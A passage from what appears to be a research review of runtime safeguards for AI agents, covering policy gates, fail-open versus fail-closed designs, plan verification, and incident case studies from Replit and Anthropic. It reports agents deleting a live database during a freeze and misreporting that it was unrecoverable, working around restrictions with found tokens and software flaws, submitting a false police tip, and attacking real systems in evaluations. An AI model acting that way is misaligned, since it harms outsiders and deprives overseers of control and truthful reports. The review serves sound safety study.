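The gate also had a benefit that the shop's scores don't show. Of the 239 successful shop runs without a gate, 52 broke the policy without spoiling the database, often by making a second change after the customer had confirmed only one. When Yu and colleagues counted only successes that followed the policy, the gate raised the success rate from 41.0% to 47.8%. That gain almost disappears if one confirmation may cover several announced changes.

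On the airline tasks, the agent often succeeds by changing nothing, as when a customer isn't entitled to change a booking. When Yu and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B, the gate reduced its database changes from 413 to 28 over 250 runs, and success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. So at least 89 of its 117 successful runs changed nothing. This kind of gain won't carry over to jobs in which the agent nearly always has to change something.

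*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models on the airline, shop and telecom tasks of τ²-bench and found that blocking slightly reduced success. The success rate fell from 72.7% without blocking to 68.9% when the harness told the agent only that it hadn't run the call. When the harness also named the broken rule and gave a hint, the rate was 70.9%, which was not significantly different from the rate without blocking. Without blocking, the agents made at least 33 forbidden changes, in 28 of 1,390 runs, so there may have been few runs that blocking could save.

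### When the gate itself breaks

A gate can crash, time out or lose its database connection. Without a verdict, the harness must either run the call (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed). *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) recommends recording such calls as "unevaluated". Counting them as compliant would overstate the agent's reliability, and counting them as violations would understate it.

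Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open so that bugs wouldn't block legitimate calls. This is reasonable in a simulation, but a broken gate then offers no guarantee of protection. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks prompts for sensitive data, fails closed because a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences the developer. But *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that stopping a robot can itself cause a failure when timing matters.

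*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a policy service with an intermediate option, in which the harness logs that nothing approved a call and then runs it. This is the default even for agents meant to obey the service's rules, so developers who want such calls blocked must set those agents to fail closed. Shaw crashed parts of the service during 17,810 calls, and no call from an agent set to fail closed ran without a recorded approval. This stricter guarantee limits speed because the service must save each decision before answering. On a laptop, one customer's agents could get about 58 decisions per second before delays became long.

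A developer can use both settings. Failing closed suits payments and deletions, while running and logging the call may be enough for an edit that the user can easily undo.

### Giving a blocked agent a plan to return to

A gate stops a bad step but doesn't supply a good one. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, try to provide the next step by checking a whole plan before the agent calls any tool:

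1. People and a model turn the domain's policy into formal rules and reusable partial plans. This took a few hours for each benchmark.
2. For each request, a model writes a plan with branches, such as "cancel if the customer booked within 24 hours, otherwise refuse".
3. A program verifier checks that every branch follows the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. If a check fails, the model gets the error and tries again, up to eight times. If it never fully succeeds, the agent uses the best plan so far.
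4. During the work, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent sees the steps that remain in the plan.

Suppose the agent tries to cancel a reservation without checking whether the customer has already flown. The monitor blocks the call and names the missing check. The agent runs the check, gets a satisfactory result and retries the cancellation, which the monitor now allows.

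He et al. compared Soteria with the same models working without a safeguard. Each cell gives three figures: the tasks completed without a safeguard, how many of those were completed without breaking a rule, and the tasks completed with Soteria. Toolathlon is a set of long tasks, and the ones used here mostly involve files and documents.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Toolathlon |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
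| GPT-5.4-mini | 48% / 34% / 60% | 27% / 20% / 35% | 12% / 2% / 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% / 28% / 62% | 38% / 34% / 46% | 14% / 2% / 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% / 30% / 70% | 39% / 32% / 56% | 16% / 5% / 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% / 52% / 88% | 54% / 46% / 90% | 30% / 12% / 19% |

With Soteria, no run broke a rule, while none of the other methods tested kept more than 93% of runs free of violations. The perfect score partly follows from the setup, because the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. Task completion is more informative. It rose for every model in the airline and shop tasks, but the two Claude models completed fewer Toolathlon tasks with Soteria than without a safeguard.

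Much of the gain in the shop came from telling the agent to act. Without a safeguard, Claude Opus 4.6 often looked up everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the required kind of change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. Soteria's plan told it which change to make and when, so these gains mostly didn't come from the agent recovering after a blocked action.

He and colleagues didn't test their monitor without a plan, so the experiments don't show how much the plan helps after a block. The nearest comparison is with AgentSpec, which blocks calls but has no plan. Over five airline experiments with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria averaged 50.8% success within the rules and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping intervals. Planning also raised Opus's average cost per airline task from $0.32 to $0.80, though it more than halved the cost of a Toolathlon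 task.

### When a block becomes a dead end

Some blocks leave the agent no permitted way to continue. In NOMOS, a model turned the instruction to authenticate the customer before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every tool, including the only two that could authenticate anyone, until the customer was authenticated. Yu and colleagues' software finds such rules and exempts the tools that satisfy them. But it checks rules one at a time, so it can miss a pair in which each rule blocks the tool the other requires.

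Missing permissions have the same effect. In a separate security test, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read data but no way to get approval for changes. Direct prompt injections succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely needed changes, success stayed at about 75%.

In other cases the agent keeps trying a blocked route even though a permitted one may exist. Reddy and colleagues describe an airline task in which the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, and all five runs failed. Sah and colleagues found 28 runs in which the reviewing model rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason. Their harness then executed the last proposal anyway, but only one of the 28 runs succeeded. They conclude that more attempts wouldn't have helped.

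A more informative refusal helps somewhat. When Sankar and colleagues named the broken rule and added a hint, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the blocked actions, compared with 5.5% after a bare refusal. The policy ruled out some of the blocked actions entirely, so the ideal figure is well below 100%. The gates in Reddy and colleagues' study also gave reasons, which may explain part of their gain.

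When an action is blocked, the message to the agent works best if it names the next step. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested this with calls that failed because the agent lacked permission. When the message gave only the cause, agents stopped without fixing the problem in at least 89% of trials. They recovered in 28% of trials when the message said "Please re-authorize to continue" and in 53% when it named the login tool.

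If the agent proposes the same forbidden call again after such a message, the harness should stop the retries and involve a person. If the policy forbids what the customer wants, the agent should say so and leave the record unchanged.

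## What have real incidents shown about agents that should have stopped?

Incidents in ordinary use or internal testing involve real databases, websites and people, but they lack the control of an experiment, where researchers choose the tasks and can count how often an agent goes too far. Public accounts of three cases from 2025 and 2026 give enough detail to trace what happened, from the agent's instructions to the changes its developer made afterwards.

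### Replit's unenforced code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a platform where an AI agent builds and runs apps from plain-language requests. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing on the live system should change. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

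The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The freeze was a constraint policy stated only in words, and the instruction to show changes was a checkpoint that relied on the agent to trigger it. Nothing outside the model enforced either one, so the agent could still run a destructive command on live data.

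When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation. By his account, it also generated fake reports and user data, and told him the database couldn't be recovered. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that reverses database changes. Vanlightly writes in *Remediation* that Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back.

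Many news reports repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked", but this isn't good evidence of the cause. A model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. After a deletion, users should check the backups themselves before accepting an agent's report that the data is gone.

Tom's Hardware reports in *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised. In a post on X, he confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. He said Replit had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically, and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan and chat without touching the code. Separate databases protect live data even if the model doesn't follow an instruction, whereas a more strongly worded instruction to freeze the code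 would not.

Most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, so they are one user's account of the events.

### Claude's workarounds on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes how Claude acted on outside websites and systems in ways that nobody had intended. Replit's agent met no barrier, but in most of these cases Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this "persistence".

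The tasks were ordinary. Park's Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), lists web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection. The table gives an example from each of Anthropic's four categories.

| What stood in the way | What the agent did |
| :- | :- |
| A university's public analysis tool returned an error | Used a flaw in the university's software to run the calculation on its server |
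| A practice form wouldn't open | Went to the real form |
| A website required an access token for its data | Used a token it had found |
| Its web tool limited the length of addresses | Used a link-shortening service |

In the last case, the software did enforce a limit, but only on the length of a URL, so a short link to the same page got through. A rule against `git push` fails to block `git -C . push` for a similar reason.

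This behaviour resembles what made gates useful in the customer service tests, where an agent that was refused looked for another way to finish. This helps when the remaining options are safe, but on the open internet a developer can't check them all in advance.

Anthropic suggests that training may encourage agents to work around restrictions. If a training task accidentally rewards a workaround, the model can learn that workarounds succeed and try them elsewhere. This is plausible, but the incidents alone can't confirm it.

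Anthropic found most of the cases by searching its own records. Starting in July, it reviewed transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to run without internet access, then transcripts of evaluations designed to use the internet. It also heard from the operator of a link-shortening service Claude had used.

The company calls the real-world impact minimal. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, so it briefed the White House and notified each agency. It also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring measures worked. It began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

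According to Park, Anthropic believes some failures might not have happened if the evaluation tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. The permission tests by Yang and colleagues support that view. But users give agents vague tasks every day, and Anthropic says it therefore also relies on training and classifiers.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

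One of the forms Claude submitted was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On the police site, it submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a killing.

This looks more like a missing rule than persistence, because the published description of the task doesn't mention any obstacle. The task called for actions on live pages, and no safeguard stopped the agent before it submitted something to strangers. Fortune reports another case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first.

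A gate that paused the agent before it submitted any form on a live website would have covered both cases. It would also have interrupted a lot of harmless work, since many search boxes are forms too. A narrower gate could let searches through and pause only when the agent is about to send a message or personal details.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. So it was the recipient's safeguard that limited the harm. That safeguard may also have helped keep the incident hidden, because no detective saw the strange tip and could ask about it. The police learned of the incident only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

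This tip did no known damage, but the delay meant an investigator could have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone at Anthropic read the transcript.

### A simulation that was connected to the internet

Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic examined those four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

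All four incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computer systems. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between that partner and Anthropic.

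As is standard for this kind of test, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. That left isolation from the internet as the main protection for outsiders, but the models had internet access.

The models then carried out their exercises against real targets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026), one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Axios reports that two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything.

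As at Replit, people had described a protection that didn't exist. Lemkin had told the agent what it mustn't do, whereas the instructions here told Claude that it couldn't reach anyone outside the test, so it had less reason to hesitate if it believed them.

The false description doesn't fully explain the models' behavior. Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation and had Claude Mythos 5 continue from it. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm but still took offensive actions. In some of the original incidents, however, the models did try to stop the task.

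Anthropic calls the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models only tried to solve their exercises and never hid evidence. It also considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The October cases were milder, but they partly complicate that reassurance because Claude used flaws in other people's software during tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

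*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier for Anthropic's test environments that flags a model when it aggressively probes the environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The harness then blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. This response is stricter than auto mode, which usually lets the agent try another approach after a block, and it suits an agent that tends to work around restrictions.

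But the classifier might not have flagged the police tip, because the agent was supposed to use real web pages in that task, and submitting a form isn't an attempt to escape.

### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

A single incident can show that a failure is possible and how it happened. Replit's case shows that an agent can violate a clearly worded freeze, but it doesn't show how many other agents obeyed one.

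Anthropic's searches show that incident rates are hard to estimate even with good records. Anthropic found the first three cybersecurity incidents in about 141,000 transcripts where it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, which puts the rate at one in 120 million. The rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, mainly because the larger set includes much work in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible. The count is also uncertain because the four attacks on one company's website are counted as a single incident.

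The searches can also miss cases. The first search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic noticed only in August, while gathering records to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The larger search found all four known incidents again, but this is weak evidence that it would find unknown ones. Even if the four were a random sample, a search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$).

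Evaluations probably turn up more strange behaviour than the same amount of ordinary work. Anthropic runs a single evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, so an action a user might never see can appear several times in the records. On the other hand, a company can search its own transcripts much more thoroughly than it can monitor activity on its customers' computers.

Comparing companies by their published incidents is risky, because a company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and reports what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search. Incidents that become public in other ways are just as selective a sample. Lemkin had a large audience and posted screenshots, while someone who lost a less important database might have restored it and told nobody.

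Incidents also can't show how many harms the safeguards prevented. If a gate had blocked the deletion at Replit, there would have been no news story. Counting blocked calls doesn't measure prevented harms either, because many of those calls may be false alarms. Estimating the harm prevented requires comparing similar work with and without the safeguard.

The same problem makes it hard to judge the changes that follow an incident. As long as Anthropic's internal evaluations have no live internet access, they can't result in another false police tip, however the model behaves. The absence of further tips would therefore not be evidence that the new training had worked. Replit's separation of databases is easier to assess, since anyone with access can test whether the agent can reach production data.

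An incident can, however, be the basis for an experiment. Anthropic edited the transcript and ran the model again, and has published that transcript for others to analyse. Researchers could replay the situation many times, with and without a particular safeguard, and measure how often the model stops. That would give a failure rate for one situation, but they would still need records of ordinary use to learn how often agents encounter it.
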